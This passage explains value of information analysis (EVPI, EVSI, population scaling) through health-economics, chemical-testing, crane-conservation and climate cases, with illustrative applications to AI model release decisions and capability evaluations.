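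The two methods gave similar sample sizes in a real example. In *A new approach for sample size calculation in cost-effectiveness studies*, Bader, Cossin and colleagues (2018) planned a trial of telemedicine for nursing-home patients with chronic wounds. A power calculation gave 306 patients, and their own method, which adds patients until the fall in remaining EVPI no longer covers the cost of adding them, gave 328. They designed it because the usual Bayesian calculation needs a prior from an earlier study of the same population, which seldom exists for a new treatment. Their method instead assumes one average difference, €968 per patient, whereas EVSI would average over all the differences the decision-maker considers possible, including those that favour the old treatment.

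Claxton (1999), in *The irrelevance of inference*, raised a deeper objection to the significance test itself. He argued that a health service should choose the treatment with the higher expected net benefit, whether or not the difference is statistically significant. The blog post *Why health economists do not care about statistical significance?* explains his reasoning. The service must give patients one treatment or the other, and it can't put off the choice. A mistake is equally bad whichever treatment is already in use, so the existing treatment deserves no special protection.

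Suppose a study of 100 pairs finds an average difference of £500, with a standard error of £500. The result is far from significant, so a service that required significance would keep its old treatment. When the result is combined with the prior, there is a 13% chance that the new treatment is worse, but its expected advantage is still £500 per patient. Keeping the old treatment for 10,000 patients therefore has an expected cost of £5 million.

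The argument's weakest assumption is that the choice can't wait. The same blog post acknowledges that decision-makers can hold back the money until they have more evidence. *Decision curve analysis* (Vickers, Van Claster and colleagues, 2023) recommends the option with the highest expected utility for people who are forced into a decision. When waiting is possible, the analysis should include it as an action with its own payoff. This matters most when one of the options is hard to undo. For example, a developer can open a restricted model later, but may be unable to recall an open one that people have copied. Even so, this is a reason to compare the payoffs of waiting and acting, and a 5% significance level measures neither.

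Significance tests are easier to defend when the person doing the analysis stands to gain from a particular answer. A developer who wants to release a model could choose a favourable prior and favourable payoffs, and outsiders would find it hard to show that these were wrong. An error rate that everyone agreed on beforehand is harder to manipulate. Claxton's rule is better suited to a decision-maker whose numbers are already accepted by the people affected, such as a health service with published guidelines, than to a company reporting on its own product.

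### Estimating EVSI in larger models

EVSI has an exact formula in the normal model, but not in most decision models. The direct method is again nested simulation. The outer loop simulates possible study results, and the inner loop draws from the probabilities updated on each result. Strong, Brennan and Oakley (2013), in *Fast efficient computation of expected value of sample information*, attributed the small number of published EVSI analyses to the computing burden of this method. Researchers have since developed several shortcuts.

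Regression works much as it does for EVPPI. For each existing draw of the inputs, the analyst simulates one study result and summarises it as researchers would summarise real data. The analyst then regresses each action's payoffs on the summaries from all the draws. The fitted values estimate what each action would be worth after each result. For the stronger release test, the fitted values for open release would approach 78.9 after a clear result and −166.7 after a flag.

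Importance sampling also reuses the existing draws. For each simulated result, the analyst weights each draw by how likely it makes that result, then averages the payoffs using those weights. Moment matching keeps the nested simulation but runs it for only 30 to 50 simulated studies, which is enough to estimate how far the study would spread out the expected payoffs. The analyst then rescales the values from an EVPPI calculation to have that spread. Gaussian approximation pulls each draw of an input toward the input's average, moving it further when the planned study is smaller.

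*Calculating the Expected Value of Sample Information in Practice* (Heath, Kunst and colleagues, 2019) compared the methods on three health models. The table gives the methods' computing times in minutes.

| Method | Chemotherapy | Chronic pain | Colorectal cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nested simulation | 60,480 | 223,200 | Not feasible |
| Regression | 6 | 12 | 27 |
| Importance sampling | 4 | 86 | 91 |
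| Gaussian approximation | 7 | 22 | 7 |
| Moment matching | 1 | 2 | 492 |

Nested simulation of the chronic pain model took the equivalent of 155 days on one processor core. All four shortcuts gave results close to those of nested simulation in the two models where Heath and colleagues could run it. The computing times are only a rough guide, since the team used fewer draws for importance sampling than for regression.

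Each method failed or struggled in at least one case. Regression gave wrong answers for the chronic pain model when the analysts summarised the data by its mean and variance, which were the wrong summaries for that distribution. Importance sampling broke down for a colorectal cancer study of 1,500 people because the probability of any exact set of results was close to zero. Moment matching was slow on the colorectal cancer model, which it had to rerun 250,000 times. Kunst and colleagues add that regression and Gaussian approximation have trouble with studies that measure more than about five outcomes. The methods' inventors took part in both comparisons, but the agreement with nested simulation is a check that doesn't depend on their judgement.

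### Tasks, repeated runs and correlated errors

In an AI evaluation, size usually means the number of tasks and how many times the model attempts each one. Suppose a dangerous model has a 0.1 probability of succeeding at each task, independently of the others, and the developer flags any model that succeeds at one or more. Suppose also that specificity stays at 0.9 as tasks are added. With the release payoffs, a test with eight or fewer tasks is worth nothing, because even with eight it would miss 43% of dangerous models. A test with nine tasks is worth 0.9, one with sixteen is worth 15.5, and one with thirty is worth 25.7.

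More attempts at the same tasks are usually worth less than more tasks. If the tasks are a sample from some wider range of work, the variance of the average score is

(B + W/R) / T

where T is the number of tasks, R is the number of attempts at each, B is the variance in success rates between tasks, and W is the variance between attempts at one task. Take B as 0.15 and W as 0.10, for a model that succeeds half the time on average. Fifty tasks attempted once give a standard error of 7.1 percentage points. Ten attempts at each reduce it only to 5.7, while 500 different tasks attempted once reduce it to 2.2. Repeated attempts help much more if the developer cares only about those fifty tasks, since B then drops out.

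Different tasks may also be near copies of each other. If a set of 500 tasks consists of 50 groups of ten variants, and scores within a group have a correlation of 0.3, the set carries as much information as about 135 unrelated tasks (500 / (1 + 9 × 0.3)). An analyst who enters 500 in the EVSI formula will overstate the evaluation's value.

Errors that every task shares are worse, because adding tasks doesn't remove them. Suppose that 40% of dangerous models have a capability that none of the tasks test. Even with unlimited tasks and no false alarms, the test would clear those models, at an expected loss of 0.08 × 360 = 28.8. The gain from opening all the safe models is 32, so the test could never be worth more than 3.2. This developer should spend the next pound on a different kind of task.

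### A trial of AI help in the laboratory

Some evaluations need people as well as tasks, which makes them expensive to enlarge. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt tasks that model how to build a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. They randomly assigned 77 people to have access to large language models and the internet, and 76 to have the internet alone. The main outcome was completing three core tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

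The team planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete all three tasks, which required about 75 people per group for 90% power. Pilot simulations suggested success rates of 53%, 58.5% and 42% for the internet group, which multiply to 13% if the tasks are independent. The team raised this to 18.8% because it assumed that people who succeeded at growing cells would also tend to succeed at producing the virus.

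Five people in the internet group (6.6%) and four in the AI group (5.2%) finished. Hong and colleagues calculate that, with so few successes, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing. Keeping the planned 90% power would have required about 440 people per group.

However, whether 153 people were too few depends on the decision. Suppose, for illustration, that a developer is considering a filter that blocks laboratory help, and that the filter is worth 10 units for each percentage point by which AI would otherwise raise novices' completion rate. A filter that also blocks many legitimate researchers has drawbacks of 50 units, so it is worth using only if AI adds more than 5 points. A filter with drawbacks of 20 units is worth using if AI adds more than 2 points. The prior for AI's effect has a mean of 15 points, the gap that experts and skilled forecasters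 predicted in a companion survey, and an invented standard deviation of 10 points.

The trial found a difference of −1.4 points with a standard error of about 3.8. If we treat all the distributions as normal, which is a rough approximation with nine successes in total, the developer's estimate falls from 15 points to 0.7, with a standard deviation of 3.6.

| | Costly filter | Cheap filter |
|---|---|---|
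| EVPI before the trial | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| EVPI after the trial | 1.9 | 8.6 |
| EVSI of a second trial of the same size | 0.4 | 4.5 |

The developer would have added either filter before the trial but would add neither after it. The trial nearly settled the decision about the costly filter, even though its result was not statistically significant and its power was low. For the cheap filter, the estimate moved from well above the threshold to just below it, so more research is now worth almost twice as much as before. On average, a study reduces the remaining EVPI by exactly its own EVSI, but a particular result can raise the EVPI.

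Such a trial can also provide more information without more participants if it measures progress along the way. Hong and colleagues tracked progress through 22 intermediate steps, and the AI group was ahead at 21 of them. In cell culture, where success was common, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others. These measures are less noisy than a rare final outcome, but they help with the filter decision only to the extent that the developer knows how partial progress relates to finishing.

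A larger sample also would not have made the result apply to other models or users. The participants had access to mid-2025 models and four hours of training in how to use them, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as an estimate of the worst case. The type of task also makes a large difference. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to language models raised novices' accuracy on computer-based biology problems from about 5% to over 17%. A developer could measure that effect very precisely at low cost and still not know how access to the models affects novices' work in a laboratory.

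## How has the method been used in health economics?

Health services repeatedly decide whether to pay for new treatments. In the UK, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises the National Health Service (NHS) on these decisions, and Australia and Canada have similar bodies. These bodies often have to give their advice soon after a drug gets its licence, when there is least evidence about it.

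Analysts who advise these bodies usually build a model of each treatment's costs and health effects and run it with thousands of random draws to find out which treatment is better value for money. An EVPI calculation needs the same draws, so it takes little extra work to estimate what more research could be worth.

### A common scale for health

Health economists also compare very different illnesses using a common measure, the quality-adjusted life year (QALY). One QALY is a year of life in full health. A year in worse health counts as a fraction of a QALY, on a scale where death is 0 and full health is 1. Researchers usually ask patients to complete a short questionnaire about their health, then convert the answers to a score using a survey of the public's preferences. In *Image-guided navigation for locally advanced primary and locally recurrent rectal cancer*, Lindenberg, Kramer and colleagues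 (2022) found an average score of 0.85 among patients who were disease-free six months after surgery. Two years in that state would count as 1.7 QALYs.

To compare health with money, analysts use a willingness-to-pay threshold, which is the most a health service will pay for one extra QALY. If λ is the threshold, then

net benefit = λ × QALYs − cost

and dividing by λ gives the net benefit in QALYs instead of money. Minelli and Baio (2015), in *Value of Information*, gave the UK threshold at that time as £20,000 to £30,000. The threshold can also stand for what the same money would achieve elsewhere. Ochalek, Gibbs and colleagues (2026), in *Modelling the cost-effectiveness of interventions to treat or prevent neuropathic ulcers*, used 38,970 rupees for Nepal, an estimate of what its health system spends to produce one QALY.

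Minelli and Baio acknowledge that QALYs depend on strong assumptions about how consistent people's preferences are. Ochalek and colleagues had no survey of Nepali preferences, so they used one from Sri Lanka. Despite these weaknesses, QALYs let a funder compare a cancer trial with a study of wound dressings, and people deciding about AI risks have no agreed equivalent.

### From one patient to a population

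Analysts scale up the EVPI per patient, as they do the EVSI, to cover everyone who faces the decision:

population EVPI = EVPI per patient × Σₜ Iₜ / (1 + r)ᵗ

Here Iₜ is the number of patients who face the decision in year t, and r is the discount rate, which gives less weight to later years. The sum covers the time horizon, the years in which the decision will still matter.

Fenwick, Steuten and colleagues (2020), in *Value of Information Analysis for Research Decisions*, give an example with an EVPI of 2 QALYs per patient and 100 patients a year over five years. The total is 943 QALYs, or about $47 million at $50,000 per QALY. Discounting at 3% a year from the second year reproduces their total. The table extends the example to other horizons and to a study that takes three years to report and doesn't benefit patients until then.

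| Time horizon | Population EVPI, immediate results ($ million) | Population EVPI, results after three years ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 10 | 0 |
| 5 years | 47 | 18 |
| 10 years | 88 | 59 |
| 20 years | 153 | 124 |

A $50 million study could not be worthwhile with a five-year horizon, but it could be with a ten-year horizon, even if the results took three years. The discount rate matters much less, since raising it to 5% lowers the five-year total by only about 4%.

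Analysts can usually predict how many people will get a disease, but they have more trouble predicting how long a decision will stay relevant, because a patent may expire or a rival drug or new diagnostic test may arrive. Fenwick and colleagues found that published studies tend to report totals for one year and then for ten to twenty years, without a clear justification. They recommend that analysts justify their choice of time horizon and show the results for other horizons.

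### Dressings for leprosy ulcers

The choice of population can matter even more than the horizon. Ochalek and colleagues used a trial of 130 people in Nepal to compare two dressings for foot ulcers caused by leprosy, one of ordinary saline and one made from the patient's own blood. They estimated that the blood-based dressing would cost 6,731 rupees more per patient and add 0.006 QALYs. The same money would produce about 0.173 QALYs elsewhere in Nepal's health system, so the blood-based dressing has an expected net loss of 0.167 QALYs per patient. However, there was a 41% chance that it was the better choice.

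The EVPI was about $133 per patient. Ochalek and colleagues put the total for five years of patients at $627,987 in Nepal, which corresponds to 1,000 patients a year with a 3% discount rate, and at $87.5 million worldwide. They concluded that further trial evidence could be of significant value.

The worldwide figure assumes that every country faces the same decision with the same payoffs, which Ochalek and colleagues' results give reason to doubt. Patients heal slightly faster with the new dressing, so it becomes cost-effective where hospital stays are more expensive. In those places, the present best choice and the EVPI may both be different.

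The analysis also leaves out some uncertainty. The hospital data gave a single weekly cost with no information on how it varied, so the team entered it as a fixed number. They found no evidence on how often simple ulcers become complicated, and none had done so in the trial, so they set the probability to zero. Fenwick and colleagues warn that fixing an input for lack of data amounts to claiming to know it exactly. They advise giving such inputs a wide distribution, based on expert judgement if necessary.

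### Navigated surgery for rectal cancer

Lindenberg and colleagues studied whether Dutch hospitals should use a system for recurrent rectal cancer surgery that shows surgeons where they are on a three-dimensional model of the patient's anatomy. In early data, surgeons removed the tumour with clear margins in 15 of 19 operations with the system and 20 of 41 without it. The system added about 0.06 QALYs and €2,896 in costs per patient, or €52,510 per QALY. This is below their €80,000 threshold, but the probability that the system was cost-effective was only 52%.

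For 250 patients a year over ten years, with a 4% discount rate, the population EVPI was almost €3.7 million. The EVPPI was highest for the chance of clear margins with each kind of surgery. Learning more about patients' quality of life and the costs of treatment was also valuable. The cost per QALY was very sensitive to the risk of the cancer progressing in the first year, but Lindenberg and colleagues did not name that risk among the inputs most valuable to study. They recommended comparing the two kinds of surgery prospectively, preferably at several hospitals, and measuring margins, complications and quality of life.

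They also modelled previously untreated advanced cancers, for which standard surgery was the better choice at the same threshold. They considered an EVPI irrelevant there because the preferred option was already clear. This was a mistake, since their model gave navigated surgery about a 22% chance of being the better choice. There are also more than five times as many of these patients, so an EVPI of a little over €300 per patient would have matched the total EVPI for recurrent cancer.

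### A recommended trial and its result

In a third case, researchers ran the kind of study the analysis recommended. Doctors can monitor how much blood a patient's heart pumps during major gut surgery and use the readings to decide how much fluid to give. The OPTIMISE trial tested this approach, along with a drug that supports the heart, in 734 patients. According to *Perioperative haemodynamic therapy for major gastrointestinal surgery*, which reanalysed the trial, 36.6% of the treated patients had serious complications or died within 30 days, compared with 43.4% of those who received usual care. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.07).

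Sadique, Harrison and colleagues (2015), in *Cost-effectiveness of a cardiac output-guided haemodynamic therapy algorithm in high-risk patients*, estimated a lifetime net benefit of £4,168 per patient at £20,000 per QALY. The 95% confidence interval ran from −£3,063 to £11,398, which implies a standard deviation of about £3,690. They assumed a normal distribution, so the unit normal loss function gives the EVPI:

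3,690 × L(4,168 / 3,690) ≈ £239 per patient

For 270,503 patients over five years, the total was £65 million. Sadique and colleagues judged this far greater than the likely cost of a definitive trial and called for one. To show that a particular trial was worthwhile, they would have needed to estimate its expected value of sample information (EVSI).

The £65 million also depends on taking the first trial's estimate at face value. Sadique and colleagues noted that a recent review of other trials had suggested a smaller benefit than doctors had believed. If we halve the expected net benefit and keep the same standard deviation, the EVPI rises to about £660 per patient, or £178 million in total. Someone who doubted the first trial's estimate would therefore have had a stronger case for another trial than someone who accepted it.

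Edwards, Pearse and colleagues (2024), in *Cardiac output-guided haemodynamic therapy for patients undergoing major gastrointestinal surgery*, reported the larger trial, of 2,498 patients in 55 hospitals. Infections occurred in 23.2% of treated patients and 22.7% of those who did not receive the treatment. Acute heart problems within 24 hours were more common with the treatment, at 3.0% compared with 1.7%. They advised against using the treatment routinely.

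NICE had recommended this kind of monitoring in 2011, and NHS hospitals were receiving a payment for each patient treated, so the trial could change a real decision. University Hospital Southampton's *Doctors warn against fluid therapy approach in surgery after global trial* describes the trial's aim as either recommending the treatment or withdrawing it from routine use. The larger trial enrolled somewhat older patients and measured infection as its main outcome, so it is not an exact test of the earlier model. But the QALYs that Sadique and colleagues projected came largely from fewer deaths in the first six months, and Edwards and colleagues found no such difference.

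One success does not validate the calculation, because a borderline result in 734 patients was reason enough to run a larger trial, and the £65 million figure may have played no part in that decision. The figure also depended heavily on the assumed time horizon. If the five-year horizon began in 2015, it ended four years before the results came out, which would make the trial worth nothing, yet the trial could have been worth a great deal if doctors would otherwise have gone on using the treatment for years after 2024.

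### Attempts to set research priorities

Those analyses each dealt with one decision, but a research funder has to choose among many possible studies. Researchers in the UK and the US have run pilots to find out whether the method could help with that choice. In 2004, a UK team published a pilot for the NHS Health Technology Assessment programme, which commissions research on treatments. A second UK pilot, *A pilot study of value of information analysis to support research recommendations* (2005), by teams at York and Sheffield, was meant to inform the research recommendations that NICE attaches to its guidance and the work of NICE's research and development committee.

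In the US, a team at Duke University wrote a report in 2012 for the Patient-Centered Outcomes Research Institute, which funds comparisons of treatments. Other researchers added the method to a process in which stakeholders ranked cancer genomics studies. Another team developed a version fast enough to use while SWOG, a large cancer trials group, was deciding on proposals. Another estimated the value of a trial comparing aspirin doses for people with heart disease.

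These pilots produced worked examples and procedures, but there is little sign that they changed what funders paid for. Fenwick and colleagues describe them as feasibility tests and do not credit any of them with redirecting money. Minelli and Baio wrote in 2015 that agencies deciding which treatments to adopt were increasingly using the method, but that research funders had taken it up much less.

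The usual alternatives to value of information analysis measure different things. Ranking diseases by the harm they cause can reveal a neglected area, but it does not identify which study to run there. Another approach is to look for treatments whose use varies widely from place to place. This variation may occur because evidence is missing or because doctors do not follow existing evidence. In the second case, a campaign to change practice may help patients more than another trial would. Value of information analysis normally assumes that doctors will follow the best available evidence, so Fenwick and colleagues recommend valuing efforts to change practice separately.

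ISPOR, a professional society for health economics, set up a task force to make the method easier to use, and it published two reports in 2020. Fenwick and colleagues wrote the first, for people who make decisions about treatments or research funding. Rothery, Strong and colleagues wrote the second, *Value of Information Analytical Methods*, for analysts. The first report sets out the order in which to calculate the measures. Analysts compare the population EVPI with the cost of research and stop if the cost is higher. Otherwise they calculate the EVPPI for each group of inputs that a study would inform, then the EVSI of particular designs, and choose the design with the highest ENBS.

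The report also asks analysts to count an easily missed harm, the health that participants lose if the study gives them the treatment that currently looks worse. Fenwick and colleagues accept that no calculation can include an uncertainty that nobody has thought of. They see this as a reason to build models more imaginatively.

### Adopting a treatment or waiting for evidence

If a health service decides whether to adopt a treatment before it considers further research, that research may no longer be possible. Once a treatment is in general use, patients may refuse to join a trial in which they might not get it, doctors may think such a trial unethical, and the manufacturer has less reason to pay for one.

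NICE asked for neither choice to stand alone in every case. Longworth, Youn and colleagues (2013) describe how it could approve a treatment, reject it, approve it while research continues, or allow it only within research. Claxton, Palmer and colleagues (2012), in *Informing a decision framework*, proposed principles for choosing among these options. Claxton, Palmer and colleagues (2016), in *A Comprehensive Algorithm for Approval of Health Technologies*, set them out as seven questions:

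1. Is the treatment expected to be cost-effective?
2. Would adopting it involve significant costs that the health service could not recover?
3. Does more research seem worthwhile?
4. Is the research possible with approval, or without it?
5. Will other uncertainties, such as the price, resolve over time?
6. Are the benefits of the research greater than its costs?
7. Are the benefits of approval greater than what it gives up?

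In the simplest case, a treatment looks cost-effective, has no large irrecoverable costs and can still be studied after approval. If the research is worth its cost, the health service should approve the treatment and run the study at the same time. If approval would make the research impossible, the health service has to weigh the benefit of approval to current patients against the benefit of the research to future patients.

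In the sample-size example, the invented health service's new treatment has an expected advantage of £500 per patient, and its best study costs £0.39 million and has an EVSI of £177 per patient. Suppose the 10,000 patients arrive at 1,000 a year. The table shows what the service would gain by withholding approval until the study's results are in, compared with approving at once and never doing the study. The figures exclude discounting and the effects on the study's participants.

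| Length of study | Gain for later patients (£ million) | Cost of study (£ million) | Loss for patients who wait (£ million) | Net gain from withholding approval (£ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.59 | 0.39 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| 2 years | 1.42 | 0.39 | 1.00 | 0.03 |
| 3 years | 1.24 | 0.39 | 1.50 | −0.65 |

If the study takes one year, the service should allow the treatment only within research. If it takes three years, the service should approve the treatment and give up the research, even though the study's value to later patients is more than three times its cost. If the service could run the study after approval, it would not have to choose between approval and research, and a two-year study would add about £1.03 million to the value of approving at once.

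Releasing an AI model only to vetted users could serve a similar purpose to use only within research, as long as the developer studied what those users did with it. Everyone else would go without the model's benefits while they waited.

A treatment that does not look cost-effective should usually be rejected or used only within research. But some evidence, such as on rare side effects or how surgeons improve with practice, can come only from widespread use. In that case, Claxton and colleagues would approve the treatment anyway, as long as the net value of the research is greater than the losses from using the treatment in the meantime.

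Irrecoverable costs can justify waiting even when research is possible after approval. Analysts usually spread the cost of equipment over all the patients expected to use it during its lifetime. If new evidence leads the service to abandon the treatment early, fewer patients use the equipment, but the money can't be recovered. The surgical navigation system needs a special operating room with built-in scanners. Lindenberg and colleagues estimated that including the cost of building one would raise the cost per QALY for recurrent cancer from €52,510 to €106,458. A hospital that would have to build the room therefore has more reason to wait for the trial than one that already has it and can try the system and stop without losing that investment.

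## What has it shown in environmental, chemical and climate decisions?

Analysts have used value of information analysis for environmental, chemical and climate decisions, even though agencies in these fields often can't call for another trial, which health economists can usually recommend. It would be wrong to test a suspected poison on people, a wildlife refuge may have only a few dozen birds, and there is only one climate to observe. The results of these analyses depend heavily on how soon the information would arrive and what decision-makers would do with it.

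### Fast and slow tests for chemicals

*Value of Information Analysis in Environmental Health Risk Management Decisions* (Yokota and Thompson, 2004) reviewed the published applications to environmental health and found that most only demonstrated the method. Yokota and Thompson thought the main obstacle was the difficulty of solving models whose inputs can take any value in a range. Some work did start from a real programme. *Tiered Chemical Testing* (Yokota, Gray and colleagues, 2004) examined one in which the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) asked manufacturers to voluntarily test the safety of 23 chemicals in stages, without clear criteria for when the data would be sufficient.

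Regression has since made the calculations much easier, but almost twenty years later EPA (2023) still found a lack of practical applications of value of information analysis in toxicology. It listed eight earlier papers and noted that none had included time in the calculation. This is a serious omission because a traditional assessment relies on a two-year rodent study and can take several years in all. Fewer than a quarter of the tens of thousands of chemicals in commerce have the traditional data that regulators use to judge health risks.

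EPA has developed a faster process, the EPA Transcriptomic Assessment Product (ETAP). Laboratory staff give animals repeated doses of a chemical for five days and then measure changes in gene activity. The process takes less than a year once the chemical is in the laboratory. Like the traditional process, it estimates a daily dose that is unlikely to harm people. According to EPA's *Value of Information (VOI) Case Study on ETAP*, ETAP costs less than the traditional process but presumably leaves more uncertainty. EPA preferred ETAP in most of the scenarios it considered because regulators could make decisions sooner.

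An invented example shows how a less accurate test can be worth more if it gives results sooner. Suppose there is a 0.3 chance that a chemical is toxic. If it is, it does $30 million of harm a year, which controls costing $10 million a year would prevent. The expected harm is $9 million a year, less than the cost of the controls, so without a test the regulator would not impose them. Perfect information would be worth 0.3 × (30 − 10) = $6 million for each year the regulator could use it. A fast test with a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9 would be worth 0.24 × 20 − 0.07 × 10 = $4.1 million a year.

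The chemical will stay in use for 20 years. If the fast test reports after one year and a perfect slow test reports after eight, the fast test improves 19 years of decisions and the slow test improves 12. The table shows each test's total value before testing costs, and the effect of changing one assumption.

| Assumption | Fast test ($ million) | Slow test ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 78 | 72 |
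| Discount rate of 3% | 57 | 47 |
| Slow test takes five years | 78 | 90 |
| Chemical stays in use for 40 years | 160 | 192 |
| Fast test catches only half of toxic chemicals | 44 | 72 |
| Any new rule takes another five years | 57 | 42 |
| Harm is twice as large | 63 | 84 |

Discounting favours the fast test because its benefits start earlier. Slow rule-making also favours it, since five lost years are a larger share of the slow test's remaining 12 than of the fast test's 19. In the last row, the harm would be $60 million a year, so the regulator would control the chemical even without a test. Waiting then leaves nobody exposed, although it may mean paying for unnecessary controls. A toxic chemical that the fast test misses also does twice as much damage.

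In *Case Study Results*, Hagiwara (2023) varied many of the same factors for EPA, including the cost of control, the type of illness, the number of people affected and the disagreement between the two types of test. The analysis also covered two types of regulator, one that weighs health benefits against costs and one that aims for a target level of risk. EPA found that the two tests usually agreed closely, which matters because the fast test loses its advantage if it misses too many toxic chemicals.

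The fast test was preferred in most scenarios, but that result depends on which scenarios the analysts chose, and it does not mean that the fast test is probably better for any particular chemical. EPA was also assessing its own product. All the figures depend on the assumption that somebody will act on the result. If a regulator or a court would accept only the two-year study, the fast test would have no value for the decision.

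In *Value of information case study*, Simon, Ryman and Becker extended the argument for speed by applying EPA's framework to the threshold of toxicological concern, a dose limit that toxicologists derive from data on other chemicals, so the chemical being assessed needs no new animal test. Using the threshold cost less than either test in all nine exposure scenarios. Their collaborators included the American Chemistry Council, a trade association for chemical manufacturers, which has an interest in avoiding tests. But the result also follows from a method that assigns a high cost to delay. A limit that is available immediately will do well unless the analysis assigns an equally realistic cost to the limit's errors.

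The same trade-off applies to the release decision. Suppose the AI model will be current for a year and its payoffs build up evenly over the year. The stronger test is imperfect, with an EVSI of 14.4, but it gives its result immediately. A perfect evaluation would be worth 32 if its result were also immediate, but it loses a twelfth of that value for each month it takes. If it takes more than 6.6 months, it is worth less than the stronger test.

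### Why the cranes abandoned their nests

In the best-documented conservation case, the sole decision-maker was the manager of the Necedah National Wildlife Refuge in Wisconsin. Conservationists had been releasing captive-bred whooping cranes since 2001 to establish a new migratory population in eastern North America. The adults survived well but rarely produced young. By the spring of 2009 they had made 41 nests with eggs, but only three nests hatched chicks and only one produced a fledgling. The parents usually abandoned the nest, and nobody knew why.

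Runge, Converse and Lyons (2011), in *Which uncertainty?*, ran a workshop to help the manager decide what to do. Experts listed 34 possible causes, kept the eight they considered most likely, and divided points among them to show how strongly they believed in each. Ten experts predicted the average outcome of each of seven strategies over ten years under each cause. They saw one another's answers and reasons and could revise their own. Runge and colleagues averaged the predictions and combined four goals into a score from 0 to 1, giving breeding success about 60% of the weight.

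Restoring meadows to provide more food had the highest expected score, 0.590. If the manager could learn the true cause before choosing, the expected score would be 0.707, so the EVPI was 0.117. The last column of the table breaks this down by cause, multiplying the probability of each cause by how much better the best strategy for that cause is than restoring meadows.

| Cause of nest failure | Probability | Best strategy | Gain over restoring meadows | Contribution to EVPI |
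|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black flies harass the parents | 29.1% | Stop removing eggs | 0.216 | 0.063 |
| Too little food at the refuge | 22.8% | Restore meadows | 0 | 0 |
| Unnatural rearing in captivity | 11.9% | Prevent disturbance | 0.056 | 0.007 |
| People disturb the nests | 10.0% | Swap eggs | 0.377 | 0.038 |
| Birds are too young | 9.4% | Restore meadows | 0 | 0 |
| Too little food at the refuge and elsewhere | 6.6% | Restore meadows | 0 | 0 |
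| Too little food in winter or on migration | 5.9% | Restore meadows | 0 | 0 |
| Biologists remove eggs too readily | 4.4% | Swap eggs | 0.226 | 0.010 |

A food shortage at the refuge was the second most likely cause, but confirming it would have been worth nothing because the manager would have restored the meadows anyway. Disturbance by people was less than half as likely but accounted for 32% of the EVPI. In this case, the values of testing each cause separately add up to the EVPI. Ruling out any one cause would leave meadow restoration as the best strategy, so only confirming one could change the decision, and at most one of the eight causes can be confirmed.

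The same analysis shows when monitoring isn't worth paying for. The refuge could monitor the number of breeding pairs, adult survival, the birds' body condition or the number of young they raised. Runge and colleagues calculated the value of resolving the uncertainty for each goal alone.

| Goal | Expected result now | Expected result with perfect information |
|---|---|---|
| Breeding pairs | 16.79 | 16.79 |
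| Young raised per pair | 0.185 | 0.232 |
| Adult survival | 0.934 | 0.936 |
| Body condition (1 to 5) | 3.050 | 3.057 |

For the number of pairs, restoring meadows was the best strategy under all eight causes, so learning the cause could not change the decision. For adult survival, the best strategy did depend on the cause, but the experts expected survival to be between 92% and 94% whatever the manager did, so choosing the wrong strategy would hardly matter. The number of young was the only measure for which the best strategy depended on the cause and choosing the right one made a large difference. Runge and colleagues therefore recommended concentrating monitoring on breeding success.

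The value that Runge and colleagues calculated for testing the black fly hypothesis depends on a doubtful prediction. The experts predicted that, if flies were the cause, the best response would be to stop removing eggs from nests that seemed abandoned, which scored 0.589. Killing the flies scored only 0.425. Runge and colleagues could not tell whether the experts meant this or whether it came from tiredness, misunderstanding or averaging. If stopping egg removal would really do no better than killing the flies, the value of testing the fly hypothesis falls from 0.063 to about 0.015, and disturbance by people becomes the most valuable thing to study. The value of studying disturbance also depends on an odd prediction, that swapping eggs would work much better against disturbance than preventing the disturbance would.

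The analysis also did not compare the EVPI with the cost of getting the information. A score of 0.117 has no obvious dollar value, and Runge and colleagues thought that whooping cranes mattered enough for the information to be worth its cost. They may be right, but a manager who could not fund every worthwhile study would still need to know what each costs.

The manager could learn by trying a strategy and watching the result, which conservationists call adaptive management. Meadow restoration, the strategy with the best expected score, would reveal little about the cause, especially if measurements of the result were imprecise. Killing flies would provide more than 60% of the EVPI, but only if the standard deviation of the measured score was 0.03 or less. With noisier measurements, stopping the removal of eggs would be the most informative strategy. A manager might therefore do better over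 several years by starting with a strategy that has a lower expected score.

Learning why the cranes failed to reproduce would have been valuable, but it was hard to do. *Prioritizing uncertainties to improve management of a reintroduction program* (2020) reports that managers and scientists were still very uncertain about the cause in 2015, even though they had repeatedly adjusted their actions in response to what they learned. EVPI measures the benefit of knowing the cause and doesn't account for the chance of finding it.

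### Trillions of dollars for climate research

The crane analysis concerned 86 birds, whereas climate analysts value information that could affect the whole world economy for a century or more. At that scale, even small improvements in policy are worth enormous sums. If world output is $100 trillion a year and grows by 2% a year, information that improved climate policy by an amount worth 0.1% of output each year would be worth about $6.4 trillion over a century at a 3% discount rate.

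Analysts get such figures from integrated assessment models, which connect emissions and warming to economic damage and the cost of cutting emissions. William Nordhaus and David Popp built an early one, PRICE, in the 1990s to estimate the value of scientific knowledge about global warming. The analyst runs the model once with the emissions policy that is best given today's uncertainty and once with a policy that can change when scientists learn more, then compares the results.

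*The $10 trillion value of better information about the transient climate response* (2015), by Chris Hope of the University of Cambridge, applies value of information analysis to how much the world would have warmed after 70 years if carbon dioxide rose by 1% a year. The traditional range is 1 to 2.8 °C. According to Cambridge Judge Business School's *The value of climate change research* (2015), Hope estimated that halving the uncertainty would be worth $10.3 trillion if governments could adjust emissions by 2020, and $9.7 trillion if they could do so by 2030. The ten-year delay therefore reduces the value by $0.6 trillion, or about 6%, which averages $60 billion for each year of delay.

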